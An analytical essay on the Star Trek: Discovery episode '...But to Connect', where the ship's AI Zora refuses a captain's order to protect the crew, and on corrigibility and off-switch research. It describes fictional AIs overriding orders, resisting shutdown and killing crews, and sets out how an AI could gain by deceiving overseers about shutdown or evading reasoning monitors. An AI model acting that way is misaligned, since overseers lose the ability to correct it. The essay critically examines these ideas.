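# The Star Trek: Discovery episode "...But to Connect" and the hearing of the sentient ship Zora

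## The episode and how Discovery's computer became sentient

"...But to Connect" is the seventh episode of the fourth season of *Star Trek: Discovery*, an American science fiction television series that ran from 2017 to 2024. Terri Hughes Burton and Carlos Cisco wrote it, and Lee Rose directed it. Zora, the computer of the starship Discovery, refuses an order from her captain, and an official comes aboard to decide whether she may stay in the ship. On the same day, delegates from many worlds meet to decide whether to attack an unknown species or talk to it.

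The episode came out in the United States on 30 December 2021, according to TVmaze's *Zora*, a dated list of the character's appearances. It closed the first half of the season, and the next episode came out on 10 February 2022. Some listings give this episode's year as 2022 because the season reached many other countries late. For example, the captioned recording in the University of Auckland's *But to Connect* (2022) comes from a New Zealand broadcast of 21 May 2022.

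The series follows the crew of the USS Discovery. The ship belongs to Starfleet, the exploring and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance with 60 member worlds at the time of the episode. The first two seasons take place in the 23rd century and the later ones in the 32nd. Apart from Zora, whom Annabelle Wallis voices, ten characters matter here:

- Captain Michael Burnham commands Discovery.
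- Saru, her first officer, was captain of the ship before her.
- Commander Paul Stamets is the scientist behind the ship's experimental drive.
- Dr. Hugh Culber, Stamets's husband, is a physician and the ship's counsellor.
- Ensign Adira Tal is a young human who carries a symbiont, a long-lived creature that normally joins only with members of a species called the Trill.
- Gray Tal, Adira's partner, is a Trill who died and now lives in a synthetic body.
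- Dr. Kovich, played by the film director David Cronenberg, is an official with a vague job and a great deal of authority.
- Cleveland Booker, known as Book, is Burnham's partner and a survivor of a destroyed planet.
- Ruon Tarka is a scientist with a weapon to offer.
- Laira Rillak is the Federation's president and chairs the meeting of worlds.

### From the Sphere data to Zora

Nobody designed Zora, whose history starts in season 2 (2019), when Discovery meets a living, intelligent sphere the size of a small planet. The dying sphere wants its knowledge to survive, so it transmits everything it has gathered to the ship. These records, called the Sphere data, cover 100,000 years.

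The sphere's records include a great deal about artificial intelligence, which is why Control wants them. Control is an AI that works for Section 31, Starfleet's secret intelligence branch. During the season it forges video of a murder, kills the staff of Section 31's headquarters by turning off their life support, and takes over officers' bodies. Burnham's mother, a time traveller, has seen a future in which Control has wiped out all sentient life. She has tried and failed more than 840 times to change that future.

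The crew decides to blow up Discovery with the Sphere data aboard to keep it from Control, but the data takes over the ship's systems, halts the self-destruct sequence and protects the empty ship from torpedoes. Burnham then leads Discovery through a wormhole about 930 years into the future, where Control cannot follow.

Den of Geek's *Star Trek: Discovery's Sentient Computer Zora is One of Season 3's Best Mysteries* treats the ship's self-defence as a sign that the merger with the Sphere data put Discovery on the path to self-awareness. If so, one of the earliest acts of the mind that became Zora was to stop the crew from destroying it. The crew had very good reasons for wanting to, and the data's resistance could have led to everyone's deaths. Stamets lived through this, which partly explains his later fear.

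The next step comes in the season 3 episode "Forget Me Not", from November 2020. Saru, captain at the time, asks the computer how to help a crew under severe stress. According to Jay Stobie's *RECAP* on StarTrek.com, an image of the sphere then flashes across a display and the computer's manner changes. Its voice changes too, with Wallis taking over from Julianne Grossman, the computer's regular voice, according to Den of Geek. Wallis had already played a ship's computer named Zora in the 2018 short film "Calypso". The computer advises Saru to share a meal with his crew and chats with him about Charlie Chaplin and Buster Keaton. Saru later tells Culber he suspects that the Sphere data has developed a wish to protect the ship and the people in it.

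Starfleet then refits the old ship with 32nd-century technology. Asked at the hearing when she began to feel emotions, Zora says she is not sure. She believes they became inevitable once the ship and the Sphere data merged, and that the new technology sped up the process.

Burnham learns of these emotions only two episodes before the hearing, in "The Examples", just after she fails to save a man who chose to stay behind on a doomed colony. In the captions of the University of Auckland's *The Examples* (2022), Zora offers her condolences because she has inferred sorrow from tiny inflections in Burnham's voice. Burnham replies that she did not know the computer had the parameters for such an observation. Zora explains that experiencing emotion leads naturally to empathy, and that her own emotions are "a recent development". Stobie's *Recap* of that episode also notes Burnham's surprise.

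In "Stormy Weather", released a week later, Zora struggles with her emotions. By now the crew has run its most thorough diagnostics twice and found no irregularities, so they know about her feelings only from what she says and does. Discovery enters a rift in space and loses all readings from outside the ship. Zora cannot push her routine processes into the background. She is acutely aware of a 0.08% variance in the shuttle bay's climate control, and Gray compares this to having to notice every breath and heartbeat. He teaches her a Trill game meant to calm sensory confusion. It helps her enough to detect damage to the hull, but when the hull gives way she has to close an emergency containment field with a crew member, Ensign Cortez, on the side with the breach, and he dies.

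In the captions in the University of Auckland's *Stormy Weather* (2022), Zora then tells Burnham that she is afraid, that Cortez's death is her fault, and that she cannot guide the ship out. She calls herself "a sentient organism living inside of a supercomputer". She asks whether Burnham has stopped trusting her, and Burnham says that it doesn't matter right now. Burnham talks about her own guilt over her parents and tells Zora that one can accept a feeling and still act, rather than treating the fear as a fault to repair.

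The whole crew soon depends on that advice. The only way out leads through heat that would kill them, so everyone except Burnham goes into the pattern buffer, the part of the ship's transporter that stores people as data while it moves them. Burnham stays on the bridge in a protective suit. When the heat becomes too much for her, she tells Zora that she trusts her and, according to Stobie's *Recap*, entrusts her with bringing the crew back, which Zora does. Jonathan Frakes, who directed the episode, said in Inverse's *Jonathan Frakes helps solve Discovery's oldest Star Trek mystery* that Burnham "is figuring out how to trust her own ship". Wallis was not on the set, and Frakes insisted on hiring another actress, Robinne Fanfair, to read Zora's lines there so that the cast had someone to act with.

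When Zora refuses an order in the next episode, the crew has recent reasons both to trust her and to doubt her. All their lives have depended on her, and she saved them. But she has also shown that fear can stop her from working and that she finds it very hard to lose a member of the crew.

### The anomaly and the missing coordinates

The order concerns the Dark Matter Anomaly (DMA), a gravitational distortion five light-years across. At the start of the season it destroys Kwejian, Book's home planet. The writers worked on the season during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave them the idea for the anomaly as an unpredictable danger that threatens everyone.

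At first the crew takes the anomaly for a natural phenomenon. Then, in "The Examples", it vanishes and reappears 4.2 seconds later, 1,000 light-years away. Nothing natural moves like that, so someone must have made it. Starfleet names its unknown makers Species Ten-C. Tarka builds a miniature of the device that controls the anomaly and works out that the real one needs a power source equal to a hypergiant star. In "Stormy Weather" the crew finds particles in the rift that exist only in the barrier around the edge of the galaxy, so the Ten-C must live outside the galaxy.

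Early in "...But to Connect", Stamets asks how many possible places of origin there are, and Zora expects at least 147, each about 100 parsecs (some 326 light-years) wide. Another starship's computer would not help much with the search, because only Discovery has the Sphere data to check against the Federation's records. Zora finds the coordinates after a week of work but declines to hand them over.

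Zora withholds the Ten-C's coordinates to keep her crew from danger, even though the anomaly may jump again at any moment and head for another inhabited world. Rillak's delegates are already arriving, and she tells them that they will soon have the exact location. Starfleet knows where the anomaly is, so anyone can still attack it, but a peaceful approach to the Ten-C requires knowing where they are. Withholding the coordinates therefore makes only the peaceful option harder to carry out.

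### Kovich's evaluation

Admiral Vance, the head of Starfleet, sends Kovich to deal with the matter as a "time-sensitive, highest priority" task. Kovich's field is cognitive science, and he specializes in artificial sentience and intelligence. Burnham would rather handle it herself. She admits that she lacks his training but says that she has "an established baseline of trust" with Zora. Kovich answers that this trust hasn't helped. When she calls Discovery her ship, he corrects her and says it is Starfleet's. He then sends her to the assembly, so Burnham, the captain whose order Zora refused, takes no part in the sessions.

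Kovich's questioning of Zora looks a little like a trial, and GamesRadar+'s *Star Trek Discovery season 4 episode 7 review recap* says that he "adjudicates the case". The recap says it echoes "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which Captain Picard argues that the android Data is a living being and not Starfleet's property. The question is similar, but Data has a formal hearing in which one officer defends him, another argues against him and a third rules. "...But to Connect" calls Zora's process an evaluation, and Kovich alone asks the questions, weighs the answers and decides.

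Nobody is assigned to prosecute or defend Zora. Saru, Stamets and Culber attend because Kovich wants their views. Stamets is terrified, while the other two believe she means well. Adira and Gray turn up uninvited to speak on her behalf. Zora hears all of it and answers for herself. At one point Stamets has her play loud classical music and calls the others into a huddle, hoping to talk without her listening. Kovich has the music stopped and says full transparency is critical to the process.

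Kovich tells Zora that if he finds she poses a risk, he has the authority to extract her consciousness from the ship and place it in another form, which she could choose. One of those present recalls that they could not remove the Sphere data in the past, and is told that technology has come a long way in 930 years. Kovich never threatens to switch Zora off, and the only proposal in the episode that could end her existence is a failsafe that she builds herself.

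Extraction is also a fairly ordinary idea in this setting. Earlier in the season, Culber and Adira helped move Gray's consciousness into a synthetic body, and his presence in the room shows that a person can survive such a transfer. But unlike Gray, who had no body before his transfer, Zora would lose hers, since she regards the ship as her body.

Kovich does not define "risk", and nobody mentions an appeal. This leaves a lot to one man's judgment, even an expert's, in a decision about where a person may live. The reason is partly haste, since Vance needs the coordinates and the anomaly may reach the next planet in its path before a full legal process could finish.

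### The rule against sentient ships

Zora would have a second problem even if she had obeyed, because Starfleet has a rule against sentient ships. Kovich tells Burnham about regulations against "fully sentient integrated units", and he describes the rule to Zora as a ban on "sentient AI being fully integrated into Starfleet systems". Stobie's *Recap* of the episode likewise says that Starfleet prohibits fully sentient AIs from being part of its vessels.

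Under either wording, the rule bans sentient AI only from controlling a starship's doors, engines and weapons. Extracting Zora from the ship would therefore satisfy it, and she would continue to exist elsewhere. When Kovich asks whether she knows of the ban, Zora says that she does, but that her sentience developed so unusually that she is unsure what the ban means for her. Her doubt is reasonable, because such a rule limits what engineers may build, and no engineer built her.

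Kovich does not say where the rule comes from. Ryan Britt's Inverse article, *Star Trek canon just radically changed one huge starship AI rule*, traces it to "The Ultimate Computer", a March 1968 episode of the original *Star Trek*. In it, Starfleet installs a new computer, the M-5, to run the whole starship Enterprise without human help. Its inventor, Dr. Richard Daystrom, has imprinted the patterns of his mind on its circuits. M-5 does well at first, but then it destroys an unmanned freighter, shields itself with a force field when Captain Kirk orders it offline, and kills a crewman who is trying to cut its power. In a war game it fires on friendly ships with full-strength weapons, killing 53 people on one and everyone aboard another. When Kirk asks M-5 what its purpose is, it answers that it exists to protect lives. He then makes it see that it has committed murder, and it shuts itself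 down.

Britt thinks M-5 is "almost certainly" the reason Kovich considers extraction, but grants that the episode never names it. Characters at the hearing instead name Control, another Starfleet AI, which did far more damage. However, the M-5 trial takes place about a decade after the fight with Control. Starfleet probably would not have put M-5 in charge of the Enterprise if Control had already led it to ban such systems, unless it did not expect M-5 to be sentient or had kept the Control affair too secret for anyone to learn from it. The order of events therefore slightly favours Britt's view, but "almost certainly" is too strong because no character makes the link.

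Nobody constructed Zora, so Britt also holds that she is nothing like M-5. But M-5 put up a force field when its crew tried to switch it off, and the Sphere data, before it had a name or a voice, did much the same when Discovery's crew tried to destroy it.

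## Zora's refusal of an order and her offer of a failsafe

Zora immediately explains her refusal. In the University of Auckland captions, she tells Burnham that if the crew had the coordinates, they would very probably travel there, and that the powers of the Ten-C would put everyone aboard in great danger. "By withholding their location, I can keep you safe," she says. Burnham appreciates the concern but answers that the decision belongs to the captain and her superior officers, and she orders Zora to hand over the coordinates. Zora apologizes and refuses again.

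Zora's premises are sound. The crew does intend to go, and a species that can build a planet-killing anomaly is dangerous to visit. But her conclusion follows only if her silence keeps the crew safe, and it may not. Delegates who cannot talk to the Ten-C are more likely to attack the anomaly, and the plan Tarka is about to offer them would send Discovery inside it. Zora also leaves out the people on other inhabited worlds, who would suffer from any delay.

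Burnham's answer relies on more than her rank. She reports to an admiral and to a president who has just gathered the worlds that the anomaly threatens. Zora has consulted none of them and knows no more than they do about what the Ten-C want. The crew also chose to join a service whose members take dangerous, sometimes fatal orders, as Kneel Before Blog points out in its review of the episode, and Zora would overrule that choice by keeping them safe against their will.

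Still, it matters a lot that Zora refuses openly. She could have asked for another week or invented coordinates, and the crew would have struggled to catch her, since no other computer has the Sphere data. The blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek likens her to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew aboard another ship called Discovery. But Zora tells her crew what she has found, what she is keeping back and why, so Burnham can argue with her and Starfleet can send Kovich.

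Daniel Tessier's *TREK REVIEW* (2022) describes the refusal as a classic case of the First Law of Robotics. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, this law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. A robot must therefore disobey an order that would lead people to harm, so the comparison fits Zora's refusal well.

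The First Law fits Zora's refusal less well once the other worlds are considered, because it covers every human being and she is thinking only of her crew. A robot that had to count everyone in the anomaly's path might well give up the coordinates. Asimov also saw the trouble with protecting people from risks they have chosen. In his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", robots keep dragging scientists away from brief, tolerable doses of radiation, until the scientists have some robots built without the law's clause about inaction.

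### The dispute over what she might do

Saru tells Kovich at the start of the hearing that he believes Zora means well. Kovich replies, "We always mean well to ourselves," and adds that the problem is what this means for others. His reply is a good one because Zora withheld the coordinates out of good intentions.

When Stamets tries to talk under cover of loud music, Kovich guesses that he wants to go where Zora cannot hear in case she reacts badly, "or possibly even vengefully". Kovich insists on openness. TV Obsessive takes this to mean that Kovich wants nothing kept from Zora and regards everyone in the room as an active participant in the assessment.

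Because Kovich assesses Zora openly, she now knows what the crew fears and what would reassure them, so a dangerous AI in her place could pretend to be safe. But secrecy would be hard on a ship whose computer runs everything, so Kovich probably never had a chance to see her unguarded. A failed attempt at secrecy would also teach her that the crew plots behind her back.

Stamets then argues that Zora is fully sentient, has unlimited access to the ship's systems, and is letting emotion override her normal functions. He warns that she might open an airlock if she got angry or fire torpedoes if she got scared, and that nobody could stop her. Den of Geek finds these arguments very fair, and TrekCore complains that the others attribute them to trauma when the ship could kill the crew in about a hundred ways.

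Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Discovery (DIS) Season 4* objects that Stamets exaggerates the threat from Control, which killed many officers but never came close to ending all life. The extinction was only a possible future. This correction is fair but does little for Zora's case, because Stamets is worried about what a mind in charge of the ship could do, and the deaths Control did cause still support that worry.

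Culber tries to reassure Stamets by pointing out that Control was never capable of emotions. "That's what makes this worse," Stamets answers. Neither man can prove much from one earlier case. Control killed without emotions, so an AI that lacks them can still be dangerous, but that doesn't mean having them makes an AI safe. Stamets has good evidence that Zora's feelings can make her unreliable, since fear froze her in the rift and now makes her disobey, but none so far that they make her violent.

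### The failsafe

After Kovich explains that he can move her out of the ship, Zora offers a compromise. She says she understands why the crew fears her after Control. She felt fear in the rift and feels it again at the thought of leaving the ship. She is as attached to it as they are to their bodies. So she has made a device that will "immediately expunge my sentience" if she shows threatening behaviour. She confirms that this would terminate her.

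TrekCore finds such an extreme offer manipulative. The word is a little unfair, since manipulation normally relies on hiding one's aim, and Zora says openly that she hopes the device will persuade Kovich to let her stay. But she is bargaining under pressure and is afraid of losing her body, so the crew should be slow to accept her offer.

TrekCore also complains that nobody argues for anything less drastic. TrekNews.net asks why no one suggests a device that would remove her sentience only temporarily. That would have addressed most of Stamets's fears better than the failsafe, because the crew could undo a mistake. Kovich's extraction is also milder than the failsafe, since Zora would survive it. She evidently prefers risking death aboard Discovery to living safely elsewhere.

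TrekCore questions whether a failsafe can reassure anyone if the being it restrains designed it, then sets the doubt aside, but it deserves more attention. The crew inspects the device, which starts a program that would completely remove Zora from the ship's systems, and declares it "bona fide". However, that program has to work inside systems that Zora runs. By the time of "Stormy Weather", the crew's most thorough diagnostics had twice found nothing irregular in her, even though she already had emotions. An inspection with the same tools might also miss a flaw in the device.

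Even a genuine failsafe might be used too late. Stamets imagines Zora opening an airlock in a fit of anger, and a person may not have time to reach the switch. No one settles what counts as threatening behaviour either, so Zora could die because of a misunderstanding.

The offer is still some evidence in Zora's favour. An AI that planned to harm the crew would have a strong reason not to give them a working way to kill it, while one that meant no harm would expect them never to use it. The crew can rely on this reasoning only as far as they trust the inspection, because a fake device would pose no threat to a hostile AI.

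Stamets says that the failsafe eases some of his concerns, though Zora still has the coordinates. Gray stops the others from moving on and calls the failsafe wrong. When Stamets says that Gray and Adira never experienced Control, Gray replies that he, as a synthetic person, and Zora are both in forms Stamets has never encountered. Adira adds that the Trill wanted to kill Adira for being the first human to join successfully with a symbiont, before realizing that they had to work on acceptance.

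Stamets answers that it isn't the same, and he is right about power, since neither Gray nor Adira controls the air that everyone else breathes. But their argument does show that strangeness alone is no reason to put someone under threat of death, so Stamets has to justify the device by what Zora can do.

He calls it a safety switch that the crew will never need if she never becomes a threat. The objection is that they cannot hold a sentient being's life in their hands for their own benefit. Marie Brownhill's review for GameIndustry.com attributes this objection to Culber, and TrekNews.net also says he dislikes the idea of such power. GamesRadar+ asks whether anyone should be able to execute a real intelligence, and Reactor's *We cannot let fear define us* (2021) calls the proposal horrid. Ex Astris Scientia raises a more practical concern that the device's existence could lead to a situation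 where someone considers using it.

The Spool's *This week's Star Trek* notes that there are practical reasons not to want a ship that can refuse orders, but that a safeguard against this restrains a sentient being in a way the crew would never accept for a humanoid. Zora's consent doesn't quite remove the problem, since she gave it to avoid extraction.

Saru then points out that anyone aboard could be a threat. He says he could find any number of ways to destroy them all, yet Stamets trusts him. Stamets replies that he knows Saru's values and that Saru would face disciplinary measures if he stepped out of line. He says the failsafe provides the same for Zora. The captions don't name the speaker of the next line, "Discipline. Not death." It is a strong retort, because Starfleet can demote, confine or dismiss Saru, while the failsafe could only kill Zora.

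Kneel Before Blog considers the argument from discipline flimsy, because a person desperate enough to destroy the ship would hardly fear a reprimand. Stamets's better point is that he knows Saru, whose conduct he has watched for years. Neither of them mentions that others could lock Saru out of the ship's controls if he tried to destroy it, whereas Zora operates the locks herself.

### A purpose she gave herself

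Kovich also says that Zora's willingness to terminate herself runs counter to her core programming. She disagrees, and he asks her to state her primary function.

Zora answers, "To care for the crew of Discovery." Kovich says that this is not the core programming of a ship's computer and asks who gave her those parameters. Zora replies that she gave them to herself.

Zora's answer explains both her refusal of the order and her offer of a failsafe, which have puzzled the others at the hearing. Her purpose is to care for the crew, which gives her a reason to keep them away from the Ten-C. The same purpose gives her a reason to accept her own destruction if she ever became a danger to them.

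Her stated purpose is also the most worrying thing she says at the hearing. It is kind, but she adopted it without consulting anyone, and nobody knew until Kovich asked. She might change it the same way. Because she decides what care requires, she can also overrule the people in her care for their own good.

### Corrigibility

AI safety researchers call the quality that Stamets is looking for corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The system should tolerate, and preferably help, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must remain correctable even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

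Zora does surprisingly well by this standard. She tells the truth, submits to Kovich's evaluation, and builds a safety measure that nobody had requested. She does worst on changing herself, because she set a new primary function without telling the crew. The refused order is harder to classify. Corrigibility in this sense concerns correction and shutdown, so an AI could decline a task and still qualify. But Burnham also corrected Zora by telling her that the decision was not hers to make, and Zora rejected the correction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility more strictly, as following a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately, and Zora fails that definition by refusing the order.

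Zora's kindness would not reassure Soares and colleagues, who argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down or given a new goal, because it could then do less to achieve its current one. They imagine an AI that must maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. An AI devoted to a crew's safety could likewise resist a crew that wanted to take risks.

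Rewarding an AI for shutting down when someone presses a button can give it a reason to manipulate whether the button is pressed, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for carrying on with its work and 2 for an ordered shutdown, and expects its programmers to press the button with probability 0.3. If it behaves honestly, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. If it can ensure that nobody presses the button through a deception that loses it 1 point of work, it gets 9, so it deceives them. If the shutdown reward is raised to 20, the AI expects 13 points from honest behaviour but can get 20 by alarming its programmers until they press the button. It gains nothing from influencing their choice only if both outcomes are worth 10.

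Soares and colleagues prove general versions of these two failures. They also want the AI to build the same obedience into any systems it creates and otherwise to do its normal job well. They found no design that met all their conditions. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

They are also wary of restraints like Zora's failsafe, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooler to counteract its heat. They think designers should build a system that doesn't want to resist, because a very intelligent one may find a way around any barrier. Zora's failsafe adds little if she is as benevolent as she seems, and she might get around it if she isn't.

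### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an AI would want to leave the final decision to a human. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human allow or stop it. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows good plans and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad.

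Zora's choice fits this pattern, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she thinks withholding the coordinates is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and handing them over is worth 0. If she withholds them whatever the captain says, she expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If she lets a captain who judges correctly overrule her, the bad case becomes 0 and she expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

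If Burnham picks the wrong option with probability *e*, she will sometimes overrule a good refusal and sometimes accept a bad one. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Zora should compare this with the better of her other options. If she is 0.6 confident that silence is right, that option is to hand over the coordinates. At 0.9 confidence, it is to withhold them without deferring to Burnham.

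| Zora's confidence that silence is right | Withholding regardless | Handing over the coordinates | Letting the captain decide | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* is below about 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11*e* | *e* is below about 0.18 |

When Zora is confident, the captain's judgment therefore has to be much better before she will defer to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not let the child switch it off. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. Zora treats Burnham a little like the toddler. She announces her plan, as the deferring robot does, but carries on when Burnham says no.

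Assuming the same error rate for every decision is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs less often when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring. In their formula, the human allows a plan of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β at 10, Burnham would wrongly overrule a good refusal 27% of the time but accept a bad one only 12% of the time. At 0.6 confidence, deferring to her would be worth about 3.4, still well above 0.

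The game leaves out much of what makes Zora's case difficult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out that the human knows the true value of the plan and the robot does not. Burnham has no such advantage, because she can't tell what the Ten-C will do either, though she can better judge how much danger her crew is willing to accept for the sake of other worlds. The game has only one human, whereas Zora's decision affects billions of people who can't switch her off. The robot in the game also has no stake of its own, so the game can't show whether the crew would wrong Zora by erasing her.

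Her confidence is the weakest point. If Zora puts the probability that she is right at 0.9 and it is really 0.6, she will expect 7 from withholding but get −2 on average. She can't detect this error from the table, because its figures are her own estimates. A year earlier, Soares and colleagues raised a related objection, that an AI unsure of its goal will still resist correction if the mistake is in how it works out what people want. Burnham faces a similar problem, because Zora is quite sure that caring for the crew means keeping them from danger.

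Two AI companies have published guidance on how their models should handle such disagreements. OpenAI announced a reorganized version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The new version is based on five values, the foundation being faithfulness to human intent, and treats people's instructions as usually the best guide to that intent. Because it lists honesty among its values and puts models under human oversight, it would favour Zora's candour but give her little room to defy a plain order from her captain. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, from January 2026, leaves more room for refusal. Claude may openly decline as a conscientious objector, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Its refusal should also aim at staying out of something wrong rather than at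 steering the outcome. Zora would not meet that standard, because she withholds the coordinates to stop the crew from going.

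## The search of Zora's code, the summit and the appeal for trust

After Zora says that she chose her own purpose, the crew searches her code. An AI that can define its own parameters must have an evolved operating system, so they expect to find traces of the change. At first everything looks normal. Zora says she would help if she could, but she doesn't know where to look.

The searchers then find a tiny area in the system's optical translator cluster that matches no known syntax. Adira had noticed it before and taken it for a leftover from a 930-year-old computer. Zora says the area seems to have appeared spontaneously. It is part of her, but she did not create it on purpose. When the crew wants a complete diagnostic, she says she has nothing to hide and gives everyone full access.

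The area holds images of Discovery's first encounter with the sphere and its journey to the future. *Star Trek Discovery Decides "…But To Connect"* (Buhlert, 2022) describes others that show members of the crew hugging, kissing and spending time together. Culber suggests that this is Zora's subconscious and that the images may be dreams, in which her new emotions sort through the sphere's memories and her own. Saru calls them a window into what she values. Culber sees connection and love in them and says, "This is why she kept the coordinates from us."

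### What the dreams prove

Stamets asks whether Zora could have chosen images she thinks they want to see. He is told that she seems to have been unaware of the area, and that there would be other signs if she had made it deliberately.

This reply has some merit. Adira saw the area before the search, so Zora can't have invented it on the spot to win Kovich over. But Adira had not looked inside, so Zora could have filled it later. Nobody recognizes the code's syntax, so nobody can know what signs of tampering to expect. The belief that Zora was unaware of the area also depends partly on her word, which Stamets wants to check.

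The value of the images as evidence depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew is 70% sure Zora is devoted to them, and that a devoted Zora would have a 90% chance of having such images. If she can't control what the area contains, an indifferent Zora might have a 10% chance of having them. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then raises the crew's confidence to about 95%. If she can choose the images, an indifferent Zora who wanted to stay aboard might well show the same ones. If the chance of that is 60%, the crew's confidence rises only to about 78%.

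Even genuine images would be weak evidence of whether Zora will follow orders. Culber says she refused because she loves the crew, so evidence of her love is also evidence that she still has a motive to refuse. The dreams make it less likely that she would turn on the crew in anger, which Stamets fears, but they give no reason to think she would let the crew take the next great risk.

Reviewers disagree about the dreams. Den of Geek initially fears another story about an evil computer but finds Zora's evident care for her crew reassuring. TrekCore accepts the conclusion within the story, but in real life would want more than a glance at some code and "a private camera roll". It also points out that Zora can read the crew's moods, but has no face or body language for them to read. It contrasts her with Gomtuu, a living ship in the *Next Generation* episode "Tin Man", which bonds with a telepath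 who can sense its feelings as well as it senses his.

The dreams could give Discovery's crew a similar view of Zora, but they may never again be such good evidence, because she now knows where that area of her code is and that people look at it. If the crew looks there after another refusal, nobody can answer Stamets by saying that she was unaware of it.

Research on real AI systems gives his doubts some support. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models how they would behave in various tests and compared the answers with what the models did. The answers predicted the models' behavior poorly, no better than their answers about AI agents in general, and tended to be flattering. Self-reports still have some value. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to choose the tasks for which they had separately reported more motivation. Developers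 can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work, which is perhaps the nearest thing to Zora's dreams. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this check will become less reliable as models grow more capable, partly because some kinds of training make them better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, also find that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

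### The assembly of worlds

The delegates at Federation headquarters have a harder problem, because they can't question the Ten-C or look inside their minds. Rillak has brought together the Federation's 60 member worlds and guests from across the galaxy, some attending remotely. The guests include General Ndoye, who represents Earth and Titan. Earth helped found the Federation but no longer belongs to it.

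Ndoye wants a decisive show of strength, and the first proposal from the floor is to assemble an armada and attack. T'Rina, president of Ni'Var, the planet once called Vulcan, favours diplomacy. Her side argues that the anomaly follows no discernible pattern, which makes it an unlikely weapon for such an advanced species. The other side answers that actions matter, whatever the intent.

Burnham supports T'Rina with examples from nature. Certain voles eat blood worms by the million, and caterpillars can strip a farmer's fields, yet nobody accuses either of malice. She is right that destruction doesn't prove hostility, and her examples are a reason to learn more about the Ten-C. But a farmer still has to save the crops, so the examples don't justify leaving the anomaly alone.

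Emperor Lee'U of the Alshain, a butterfly-like people, makes a more practical argument for contact. According to TrekNews.net, his people were aggressive when they met Burnham earlier in the season, and she offered them friendship anyway. He would do the same for the Ten-C. His presence at the assembly is evidence that this approach sometimes works, though the Alshain were never powerful enough to destroy the Federation if it failed.

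Tarka then interrupts to say that they are all losing sight of the real problem, the anomaly. Starfleet has already fired 1,600 quantum torpedoes into it without success. He has designed a weapon to disconnect the device at the anomaly's centre from its power source. Discovery would jump into a calm area around the device, release the weapon and leave, all in less than five seconds.

Burnham recognizes the weapon as isolytic. The Khitomer Accords, a centuries-old treaty, ban such weapons, which do irreparable damage to subspace, the medium that makes faster-than-light travel possible. Ships might never again be able to cross the damaged region at warp speed. The blast could also travel through the anomaly's wormhole and hit whoever is on the other side, which Tarka calls "collateral damage". Burnham answers that the Ten-C could see it as an act of war and retaliate with unknown firepower.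 Tarka replies that doing nothing is far riskier and that billions could die while the Federation holds on to its ideals.

Rillak reduces the debate to two options, approaching the Ten-C or destroying the device immediately, and calls a recess.

During the recess, Book reminds Burnham that she was once the first to jump into action against the Klingons. She replies that she understood Klingon culture, but nobody knows anything about the Ten-C. She is sure diplomacy will save the most lives in the end, but Book is not convinced.

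Neither of them offers an estimate, and the answer could go either way. Suppose that contact takes a month, that the anomaly would kill a billion people on average in that time, and that Tarka's weapon has an 80% chance of working. An immediate strike would then save 0.8 billion lives on average. But the Ten-C might retaliate by destroying 60 worlds of a billion people each. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected loss is 0.6 billion lives and the strike is the better choice. At 2%, the expected loss is 1.2 billion and contact is better. These figures are invented, and they favour Burnham by assuming that talking will succeed. Nobody at the assembly has met the Ten-C, so nobody could tell whether the risk is 1% or 2%.

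A better argument for her side is that the delegates can still use the weapon if talks fail, but if they use it first they can't undo the damage to subspace or the offence to the Ten-C. This would be a good reason to attempt contact with a deadline and keep the weapon ready. One delegate calls for countermeasures early on, but Rillak never puts a combined plan to the vote.

### The people behind the two proposals

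Tarka admits to Book, but not to the assembly, that he wants the device's power source, which would survive the blast, to reach a parallel universe without war. He hopes to find a friend there, a fellow scientist. The Emerald Chain, a criminal syndicate, had held them both in the same lab. His motive is sympathetic, but it gives him a personal stake in acting quickly, and the delegates ought to know about it before they judge his account of the risks. By contrast, when Burnham asked Zora why she was withholding the coordinates, Zora told her immediately.

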